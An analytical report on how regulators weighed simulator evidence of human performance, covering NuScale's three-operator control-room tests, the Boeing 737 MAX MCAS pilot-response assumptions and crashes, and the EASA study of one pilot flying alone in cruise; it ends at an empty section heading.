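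NuScale records problems with the displays, procedures or staffing as "human engineering discrepancies". Discrepancies that could affect plant safety get priority 1, and those among them that raise a nuclear safety concern require a retest. Priority 2 covers possible effects on the plant's performance or on whether equipment meets the licence's conditions for use, and priority 3 covers the rest. After the 2018 validation, NuScale changed the simulator's displays and procedures to resolve discrepancies and used the changed version for the next test. Before a real plant starts up, an inspection must confirm that its control room matches the approved design.

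### Three tests, from six operators to three

In August 2016, two six-person crews each worked through three scenarios. Each crew had a shift manager, a supervisor, a technical adviser and three reactor operators. One scenario involved the loss of the digital systems that run the plant in normal operation. The engineers who designed those systems did not consider a complete loss credible, but the testers included it because it covers many smaller failures.

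Both crews finished all the required tasks in time, and the average situation awareness score was 93%. NRC staff, who watched one of the two weeks of testing, saw operators notice an unexpected rise in one reactor's power within seconds of it appearing on the display. The participants were former licensed operators who had also worked for NuScale, for example analysing the operators' tasks, so the 2016 result is weaker evidence about operators new to the plant.

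In 2018, the integrated system validation took seven weeks, and NRC staff watched two of them. The participants had received 260 hours of classroom training and 120 hours of simulator practice, with quizzes and trial scenarios. The test produced discrepancies, but the NRC found that none had direct safety consequences or led to a significant operating error. The agency saw the results as further support for a crew of six. Its staff also checked the computerised procedures against design guidance and found, for example, that operators could not write notes in them. NuScale could not add that feature at the time, so the staff accepted notes on paper or in an electronic log.

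The good results led NuScale to try a crew half the size in May 2019. It selected six of the 2018 participants, based on availability and where they lived or worked, and formed two crews of three. They had four hours of classroom refresher training and 30 hours in the simulator. None held an active operating licence at the time.

The crews first rehearsed with the 2016 scenarios, which NuScale had written for six people. They finished every timed task within its limit, and their average awareness score was again 93%. NuScale wrote new scenarios for the test itself because it had circulated the old ones internally and sent them to the NRC. Only three of the 20 events in the new scenarios had come up in training.

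In one scenario, coolant leaked from a module and the crew had to inject more water. The testers had arranged for the fuel to be damaged whatever the crew did. Another scenario combined a severe accident on one module with trouble on a second. In the last, one event affected all the modules at once and the crew had to shut down each one by hand, though without time pressure. Both crews met all the pass criteria. The only unfinished task was an administrative one with no time limit, which was set aside to deal with a problem on a reactor. Observers noted small lapses in communication and administration, but nobody operated the wrong component.

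| Position in the crew of three | Average workload (0–100) | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and shift manager | 18 | 11–25 |
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15–28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10–15 |

The highest single rating was 80, for frustration, from a supervisor in the scenario that the crew could not win. Awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100%, averaging 97%. These results are good, but low workload in what should be the hardest conditions may mean either that the plant is easy to run or that the scenarios were not hard enough. Neither crew came close to failing, so the test did not show how much more work three people could handle. The awareness questions also can't distinguish a good crew from an excellent one, because almost everyone answered them correctly.

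### Why the NRC accepted three operators

NRC staff watched video recordings of all the 2019 trials. They reasoned that a crew able to handle accidents beyond the design basis, on several reactors and under stress, could also handle milder events that require fewer actions. The low workload and high awareness scores supported this, as did the small number of human actions the safety analysis requires.

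NuScale also argued that extra operators would not improve the chance of success, because one person can perform either of the two critical actions. This is persuasive for carrying out the action, which takes a few simple steps, but less so for noticing that it is needed, since a fourth person might see a cue that three busy people had missed. The NRC relied on the clarity of the cues and on the test results to address the risk of a missed cue.

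The staff also asked about a gap in the test. The plan lets one of the three operators be elsewhere on the site, but all three were in the simulator from the start of every scenario. NuScale replied that two people could begin to stabilise the reactors and leave some of the emergency paperwork until the third returned. The staff agreed, because no design-basis event requires operator action and one person can do each critical action. NuScale's answer is probably right, but it rests on analysis because no crew of two attempted the scenarios.

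### Doing without a technical adviser

The proposal also removed the shift technical adviser, a post created after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Studies of the accident concluded that operators needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing abnormal conditions, so the NRC required every plant to have an adviser on duty by January 1980. The adviser had a degree in science or engineering and training in accidents, and advised the shift supervisor without operating the controls or giving orders.

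The NRC meant the post to be temporary, until operators had better qualifications and control rooms had better displays, but it never defined how much better they had to be. In 2021 every operating power reactor in the United States still had an adviser, although a senior operator with the right education may fill the role.

The NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners, explains why NuScale could operate without this adviser. The displays do much of the monitoring that advisers do elsewhere, and they direct the crew to the right procedure. The second senior operator can check the supervisor's judgement. Operators' training includes thermodynamics, reactor physics and the management of core damage. If something happens that no procedure covers, the crew has time to call an engineer. The staff accepted the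 proposal only because the better training was combined with a simpler plant and its displays.

NuScale had also reviewed each of the adviser's 32 tasks. It split some of them, which added five, and removed ten that were duplicates or no longer necessary, leaving 27. Seventeen were oversight tasks, eight concerned the emergency plan and two were administrative notifications. The company concluded that giving the oversight tasks to the supervisor alone would add no significant work, because the supervisor already shared them with the adviser.

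This count misses part of the adviser's purpose, which is to repeat the supervisor's assessment and so catch errors in it. That repetition looks redundant in a list of tasks. The second senior operator can do some of this checking, but is also working at an operator station and may come to share the supervisor's mistaken picture of the plant. An adviser with no duties at the controls has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

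The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who review the NRC's safety decisions, raised a similar concern. Its letter to the NRC's management, *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), endorses the crew of three and the removal of the adviser, citing the passive cooling, the displays, the simulator tests and the ease of shutting a module down. But the committee called the change a major departure from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. It recommended independent engineering expertise for the crew during the first start-up and the rise to full power, until operators had experience with several modules.

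The committee also warned that operators might become over-confident in the computerised interface. It wanted them to practise with confusing partial failures as well as complete ones. A screen that shows 11 reactors correctly and one wrongly is much harder to notice than a dead screen. The frozen gauge at Buncefield was similarly hard to notice. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a paper on the value of an independent adviser, which the NRC published, but he described the staff's arguments for removing the post as solid.

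The NRC issued its final evaluation five days after the committee's letter. The conditions of approval include neither the extra engineer at start-up nor the drills with partial failures. The NRC (2021) replied to the committee in June that its staff would check the conditions when a company applied to use the plan. It also reviews training programmes at that point, so it could still require the drills.

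### What the tests leave unproved

Two crews ran three scenarios each without a failure, but six trials are too few to show that the failure rate is low. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, on the failure rate in scenarios like these. That bound assumes the six trials are independent. For the share of crews that would fail, there are only two observations, and the bound rises to 78%.

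The true failure rate is probably far lower, since the recorded times give more information than a count of passes. A crew that needs 10 of the 90 minutes available is much further from failure than one that needs 85. NRC staff saw the times, but NuScale treated most of them as proprietary and removed them from the public reports, so outsiders can't judge the margin.

The crews' preparation also differed from that of long-term plant operators. They had trained intensively, knew they were being tested and expected something to go wrong. Each scenario took at most a morning or an afternoon, so the test included no night shift. The scenarios concentrated on high workload, but the more likely problem at a plant with this much automation is long periods with little to do. A reactor operator who reports a workload of 13 during a severe accident may have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.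 No test in the series measured how well an operator notices a subtle fault after six uneventful months.

Engineers normally check a training simulator against records from the real plant, but no NuScale plant existed, so NuScale Power checked its simulator against design calculations instead. The simulator room matched the layout of the planned control room, apart from the ceiling height, some movable furniture and two large columns. Those differences matter less than a possible error in the physics. If a real module lost water faster than the model predicts, every crew in the trials would have had more time to respond than a real crew would. The advisory committee wanted assurance that the models describe the plant as built.

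### What the approval covers today

The approval does not itself permit anyone to run a plant with three operators. A company that applies for a licence can use the staffing plan as its technical basis when it asks for an exemption from the usual rules. It then has to show that the plant still has the features on which the NRC relied:

- The analysis of design-basis events counts on no operator action.
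- There are only two important human actions, and one operator can easily recognise the need for each and perform it from the control room.
- The displays keep the monitoring of safety functions, the tiered alarms and the direct links to procedures.
- Operators' training covers engineering fundamentals, the particular plant and the management of core damage.

The applicant must also evaluate any change to the assumptions behind the tests, such as a separate team for refuelling. These conditions partly cover the modules NuScale was already planning, which were larger than the 50-megawatt ones modelled in the simulator. If the larger modules needed new operator actions, the conditions would no longer hold and the company would have to evaluate the staffing again.

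In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still included the original design in its *Design Certification Rule for NuScale*. The NRC drafted that rule around a crew of six, so a plant using the certified design would need an exemption to run with three. NuScale has since developed the US460, a design with larger modules, and NRC staff have briefed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on its human factors. No NuScale plant has operated yet, so the evidence for a crew of three still comes from the simulator and analysis.

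### Part 53 and plants that need no help in an accident

NuScale's plan kept operators whom the NRC examines and licenses individually. The Part 53 rules of 2026 make room for a different kind of operator at some plants. In the version that the NRC proposed in October 2024, a plant could employ "generally licensed" operators if its safety did not depend on people during an accident. The plant's owner would train and examine them under a programme that the NRC had approved, and they would hold their licences under the rule itself, without individual applications to the NRC. The proposal set roughly these conditions, though the final rule may word them differently:

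- The plant stays within its radiation limits in design-basis accidents without any human action.
- It also meets the criteria for other accidents, including much less likely ones, without human action.
- The features that perform its safety functions are ones that credible human errors cannot disable.
- It has enough independent layers of protection without counting people as one of them.

NuScale's original design relies on operators to add water in some very unlikely accidents, so it might not qualify. The condition on human error would be hard for many machines to meet, and the overfill switch at Buncefield would not have met it.

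Under the proposal, generally licensed operators would still have to monitor the reactor, be able to shut it down immediately, send out maintenance staff and carry out the emergency plan. The proposal would also replace the technical adviser with a qualified engineer or scientist who must be available to the crew but need not be in the control room.

The NRC's March 2026 guidance lets its staff scale their human factors review to the plant. The staff first establish what people do there and which tasks affect safety, then choose which criteria apply and how closely to examine each. NuScale went through all 12 elements of the standard review. A plant with no credited human actions could have a much shorter review, since testers would have no time limits to check a crew against. Reviewers would still have reason to test maintenance work, for example by checking whether a technician could leave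 a safety valve in the wrong position without anyone noticing.

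## The Boeing 737 MAX: a pilot response assumed without a full test

NuScale put its crews through whole simulated accidents before it asked the NRC to rely on them. Boeing made airline pilots the fallback for a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX, but its simulator tests left out the failed sensor and most of the alarms the pilots would face. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

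### What MCAS did

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's engines are larger than the previous 737's, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too large. To counter this tendency, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

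MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that pilots use to trim the aircraft (balance it so that it holds its path without constant force on the controls). MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described this design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019).

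At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

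The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading stuck too high, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already put a more cautious MCAS on a US Air Force tanker, the KC-46. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot stop it by pulling back on the control column.

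### The pilots as fallback

Pilots already trained for an emergency called a runaway stabiliser, in which the trim motor drives the stabiliser towards one end of its range. They were taught to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, disconnect the motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway and respond in the same way.

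Most of the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing described it to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 presentation, but later asked for references to it to be removed from documents for airlines.

Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force and follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

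According to the House committee, the guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, looked for the studies behind the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction times and found none. The panel also noted that pilots in real accidents sometimes took much longer.

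The assumed response then determined the hazard rating. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating sets how reliable the equipment must be. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning a rare event that might reduce control or add to the crew's work. The rating was reasonable if pilots always stopped the movement within seconds. A "major" rating did not require redundancy, such as a second sensor.

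The calculation left out the chance that the pilots would fail. In 2002, the FAA and industry had concluded in a joint study that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor sticks high once in 100,000 flight hours, and regulators accept no more than one resulting crash in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures. Crews could then fail to cope in at most one case in 10,000. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 30,000 realistic simulator trials without a failure. No manufacturer could run that many, so it makes sense that the FAA advises designers not to let the failure of a single part cause a catastrophe.

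### What the simulator tests contained

Boeing did test the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. The testers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. They did not simulate a failed sensor. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. In flight, a sensor that reads too high also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on its side of the cockpit and sets off a stall warning.

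| What the pilots would notice | Boeing's tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose going down | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

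The tests could show whether a pilot can stop a runaway stabiliser when it is the only problem, but not whether the pilot would recognise it among several other alarms. Diagnosis is the part of the response that extra alarms are most likely to slow. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* states that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after the 2016 change. The NTSB, however, reports that pilots repeated the evaluation in a motion simulator, again without simulating the failed sensor, and that the rating stayed the same.

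Boeing's engineers came close to identifying the missing scenario several times. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, MCAS kept undoing a test pilot's trim in flight, and an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't think it was a safety issue.

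At a meeting on 22 June 2016, participants noted that a faulty sensor would also trigger other systems, such as the stick shaker. They considered MCAS's effect small in comparison and saw no need for a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than a single one. They recorded their reasoning in an email about the meeting rather than in the formal certification documents.

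### The ten-second result

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer described simulator trials in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot steadily tightens. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and rated the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft was going too fast to recover. The engineer asked colleagues whether "hazardous" was the right rating for the failure, or whether they should raise it to "catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would react too slowly.

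Boeing kept the "hazardous" classification for the wind-up turn because it assumed pilots would be trained to recognise the runaway and would work as a team. The trials also took place more than three years before Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far.

One slow pilot out of two is too little data to show how common slow reactions are, because the 95% interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1% to 99%. But it does show that trained pilots don't always react quickly. A more careful company would probably have tested dozens of airline pilots or changed the design so that a slow reaction did no harm.

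Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA prepared, approved or received these documents. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the agency, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents with it. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing about the pilot's slow response, or that the system relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

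The FAA had an incomplete picture of MCAS. Boeing presented it as an extension of an existing trim system, and the international panel found that nobody had updated the certification plans after the 2016 expansion. Boeing says it told the FAA about the expansion many times and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. The FAA left final approval of two of the relevant safety analyses to Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

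### Three crews and the same fault

The fault first appeared on the flight before Lion Air 610, on the same aircraft with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected the trim, and MCAS acted again several times before they noticed the pattern.

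The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. They did what Boeing had assumed a crew would do, but only after several activations.

On Lion Air 610, the next crew faced the same sensor error. The stick shaker started at take-off, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, since the cockpit displays disagreed. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every activation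 except the last few, which they did not fully correct. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and a general caution alert came on. MCAS then pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds after it stopped, the captain corrected part of the movement. MCAS acted again about five seconds after he finished. At least 17 seconds after the first movement began, the crew had still not used the cutout switches, compared with the four seconds in the FAA's guidance. The captain countered the second movement, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The pilots then discussed and moved the cutout switches.

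The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim that the captain had been using to raise the nose. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Two short nose-up trim movements about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft dived. It crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

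Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. A pilot who responds slowly at first may therefore become unable to make the assumed response.

### Crews and maintenance

Some investigators and aviation experts think that crew performance and maintenance deserve more of the blame, and the evidence for this is solid in the Lion Air case. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, describes a faulty sensor on the aircraft and an incomplete defect report after the previous flight. The contributing factors quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives include a sensor calibration error that nobody caught. The previous crew had not recorded that the stick shaker activated or that they used the runaway checklist,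 so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. The accident crew also had weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating, which their trainers had already seen.

The dispute over Ethiopian 302 is sharper. Its crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked, because on 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian investigators' final report in December 2022 nevertheless gave repeated nose-down movements from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the single probable cause, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

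The NTSB (2022) published its own comments because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the report. The NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some of those involved thought that pilot performance had played a greater role than the design. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, wanted a fuller explanation of why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

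These critics are right that a better response could have saved both aircraft, as the earlier Lion Air crew's landing suggests, but this does little to support Boeing's assumption. The fallback role had to suit the pilots airlines employ, including ones whose trainers had noted weaknesses, and only one of three crews landed. Maintenance errors explain why the Lion Air aircraft had a bad sensor, but sensors fail for many reasons, and a safe design has to cope with a bad one. The NTSB, which pressed hardest for more attention to the Ethiopian crew, had concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts.

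### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, grouped here by subject:

- Boeing, and then the makers of all other large airliners certified in the US, should reassess any design that relies on an immediate and correct pilot response, taking into account every alert that could accompany the failure. Where needed, they should change the design, procedures or training.
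- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- The FAA should develop methods for checking assumptions about pilot response, then write them into its rules and guidance.
- It should set design standards for tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require these tools in airliners.

The last group addresses a problem that predates the MAX. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the sequence of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the fault or connect it to the right procedure.

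### The redesign and the rules up to 2026

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had shifted part of the pilots' role to the machine. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so the differences of 20 and 59 degrees on the accident flights would have disabled it. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it moves the stabilizer little enough that pilots can counter it with the control column alone. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. A slow pilot response is now much less dangerous, which is probably a more reliable improvement than any attempt to make pilots respond faster.

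In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times. Another provision concerns the pilots who take part in training evaluations. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* describes the resulting December 2021 policy, under which airline pilots with varying experience, from US and foreign carriers, work alongside test pilots. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA drafted interim policy on this in *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*. The ten-second result looks like the kind of information this requirement should bring out.

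Progress on a general method for checking response times appears to have been slower. The FAA (2021) was starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. After a committee called for it to reconsider how manufacturers assess human error, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate existing rules, policy and standards. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, of the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, then reviewed research to help the FAA improve its treatment of human factors.

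Industry has also written guidance. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) included pilot response time and representative pilots among the twelve topics in its report (GAMA, 2023). GAMA followed it with *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Both documents are useful, but manufacturers are not required to follow them.

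The FAA went further in certifying the smallest model, the MAX 7, in August 2026. The FAA (2026) stated that its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. According to the Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026), the agency required changes to the flight-control software and alerting system to address the 2020 Act and NTSB recommendations.

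After Boeing redesigned MCAS, pilots still had to deal with the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring every MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds a calculated value to the sensor readings, and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing is introducing both on the largest MAX, the 737-10. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a pilot procedure much simpler than today's long checklist.

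The deadlines in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) run from the certification of the 737-10. One year after certification, the FAA may no longer approve new MAX aircraft without the required changes, and after three years no MAX may fly without them. The 737-10 was near certification in July 2026, when Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that planned flight tests had ended after 976 flights.

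## The European study of one pilot alone in cruise

Each of the 737 MAX crews had two pilots to share the work of diagnosing the fault. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for hours at a time while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a study of this proposal, and the work ran from 2022 to 2025. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the study, and researchers from the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) worked on both simulator experiments.

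### The proposal

Under "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots fly the take-off, climb, descent and landing together. In cruise, one of them rests for up to two and a half hours while the other has the controls. The autopilot stays on, and the solo pilot has to call the other back for anything one person shouldn't handle, such as a serious failure or a diversion. Later, airlines might fly large aircraft with one pilot from take-off to landing, which EASA calls single-pilot operations.

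The manufacturers argue that cockpits already automate enough of the cruise for one pilot to manage it with some new systems, procedures and training. The proposal also aims to cut costs by reducing the number of extra pilots that airlines put on their longest flights so that the crew can take turns resting. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, did not expect savings under the present limits on pilots' duty hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to relax those limits.

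Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise, then recover for 20 minutes before taking the controls. The proposal would roughly triple the time allowed for sleep and make it routine.

### What the second pilot does

The second pilot's role is easy to underestimate because much of it consists of being present and awake.

| Function of the second pilot | What might replace it | Main gap |
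|---|---|---|
| Checking the other's actions and decisions | Automatic checks and self-checks | Automation can check only predictable tasks, and people miss their own mistakes |
| Sharing the flying, navigation and radio work | More automation, or waking the resting pilot | The resting pilot needs time to wake up and get a briefing |
| Noticing that the other is ill or drowsy | Sensors, or visits from cabin crew | Both are slower or less accurate than a colleague |
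| Taking over from an incapacitated colleague | Autopilot, until the resting pilot is ready | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
| Taking the controls during a toilet break | Nothing specified yet | Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks, on average |

### Equivalent safety as a criterion

EASA requires the new operations to be at least as safe overall as today's two-pilot flights. With this human benchmark, the regulator does not have to name an acceptable accident rate. But airline accidents are so rare that counting them in a trial could not show how the two ways of flying compare.

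The researchers therefore started with a description of how two pilots handle 25 kinds of situation, from a radio call to an engine failure. For each one, they worked out which safeguard would be lost without the second pilot and what would have to replace it. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and the two simulator experiments.

For example, if airspeed changes unexpectedly, the autopilot has probably disconnected or failed, so the pilot has to act at once. The same fault may set off other warnings, as it did on the 737 MAX, and a pilot alone has no one to question a wrong diagnosis. The researchers concluded that equivalent safety here requires a system or procedure that helps the pilot choose the right action and then checks that action.

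A few situations give the resting pilot very little time to respond. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act sensibly for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time, and the researchers could not say whether 15 seconds is enough. A sleeping member of a three-pilot crew has the same problem today, but two others are awake at the controls.

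This method is stricter than the criterion, because flights could be equally safe overall while being worse in some situations and better in others. Solo-cruise aircraft would probably start an emergency descent automatically, and their pilots might be better rested, though the study could not determine whether they would be. But the flights most likely to adopt the proposal often carry three or four pilots now, so a two-pilot crew may be too low a benchmark for them.

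### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports trials with nine crews in Munich in September 2024. The 18 participants, all men, were mostly airline pilots with experience on the A350, and the team excluded pilots who worked for manufacturers. The captain always left to rest while the other pilot stayed at the controls.

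Each crew flew two scenarios. On a flight to Buenos Aires, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated, and the other lost fluid just as the captain returned.

The pilots rated their workload from 0 to 10 on the NASA Task Load Index, separately for the time alone and the time together. The researchers also calculated situation awareness from the pilots' own ratings, as SA = U − (D − S), where U is how well the pilot understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much attention the pilot could supply. A pilot who gives 6 for understanding, 7 for demand and 5 for supply scores 6 − (7 − 5) = 4. Such a score may be too high, because a pilot who has missed something important doesn't know it and may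 rate his understanding highly.

In the passenger scenario, the solo pilots rated mental demand at a median of only 3 and their own performance at a median of 9. They had more trouble deciding when to call the captain back. They called between 12 and 38 minutes into the segment, and five of the nine waited more than 35 minutes, although the cabin crew had reported the passenger unconscious at about 20 minutes. Those who called early had less work later.

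One solo pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and the crew caught the mistake when they reviewed the decision together. In another crew, the returning captain made the same mistake, and the crew eventually chose Rabat. In these cases, cross-checking caught errors by the returning pilot as well as by the one who had been alone.

The hydraulic failures gave some solo pilots a high workload, though crews varied a lot. The participants thought one person would need a working autopilot to complete all the actions.

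The procedure also told the returning captain not to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. Captains in five of the nine crews broke this rule, two of them by about 12 minutes. This did no harm here because they had not slept; the researchers had taken them to a briefing room or coffee bar. But several pilots called a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency, and people judge their own grogginess badly, so a captain who is still drowsy but feels fine would probably break the rule too.

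### Five crews and an engine fire

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, describe an experiment in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, in which the resting pilot really slept. The team had planned for ten crews to visit twice each but recruited only five, which each came once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours of sleep, and the flight started at six. The captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

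For two crews, the solo segment ended as planned after two and a half hours, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes later. In the other three crews, the pilot flying alone learned after 67 minutes that the destination had closed and had to wake the first officer. The fire started three minutes after that news. Sleep recordings, which worked for two of these three first officers, show they had been awake for about four minutes by then.

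| Average time from the fire warning | First officer long awake (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The last row matters least, because clearing the warning is not urgent and one crew's 11 minutes account for most of the gap. The times for the urgent steps look almost equal, but five crews are too few to show that they are. If the times follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference in fire-button times runs from about 70 seconds faster to 80 seconds slower for the woken crews.

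One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. With only three crews, the 95% interval for how often a woken first officer would judge himself unfit is about 1% to 91%.

The test conditions were also fairly mild. The two recorded first officers slept for an average of 38 minutes and woke from the lightest stage of sleep, whereas people who wake from deep sleep are usually groggier. Both pilots were in their seats when the fire began, so no captain had to fight it while his colleague was still asleep.

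Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Those on the full-length segment reported high boredom. These ratings may be worse than on a real flight, because the pilots had started in the middle of the night and could not have coffee or food. But some captains moved less and called the cabin or air traffic control less often to avoid waking their colleague, and captains could easily do the same on a real flight. They also hesitated to end the segment, even though they quickly saw that the airport closure required it.

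### A pilot who falls ill alone

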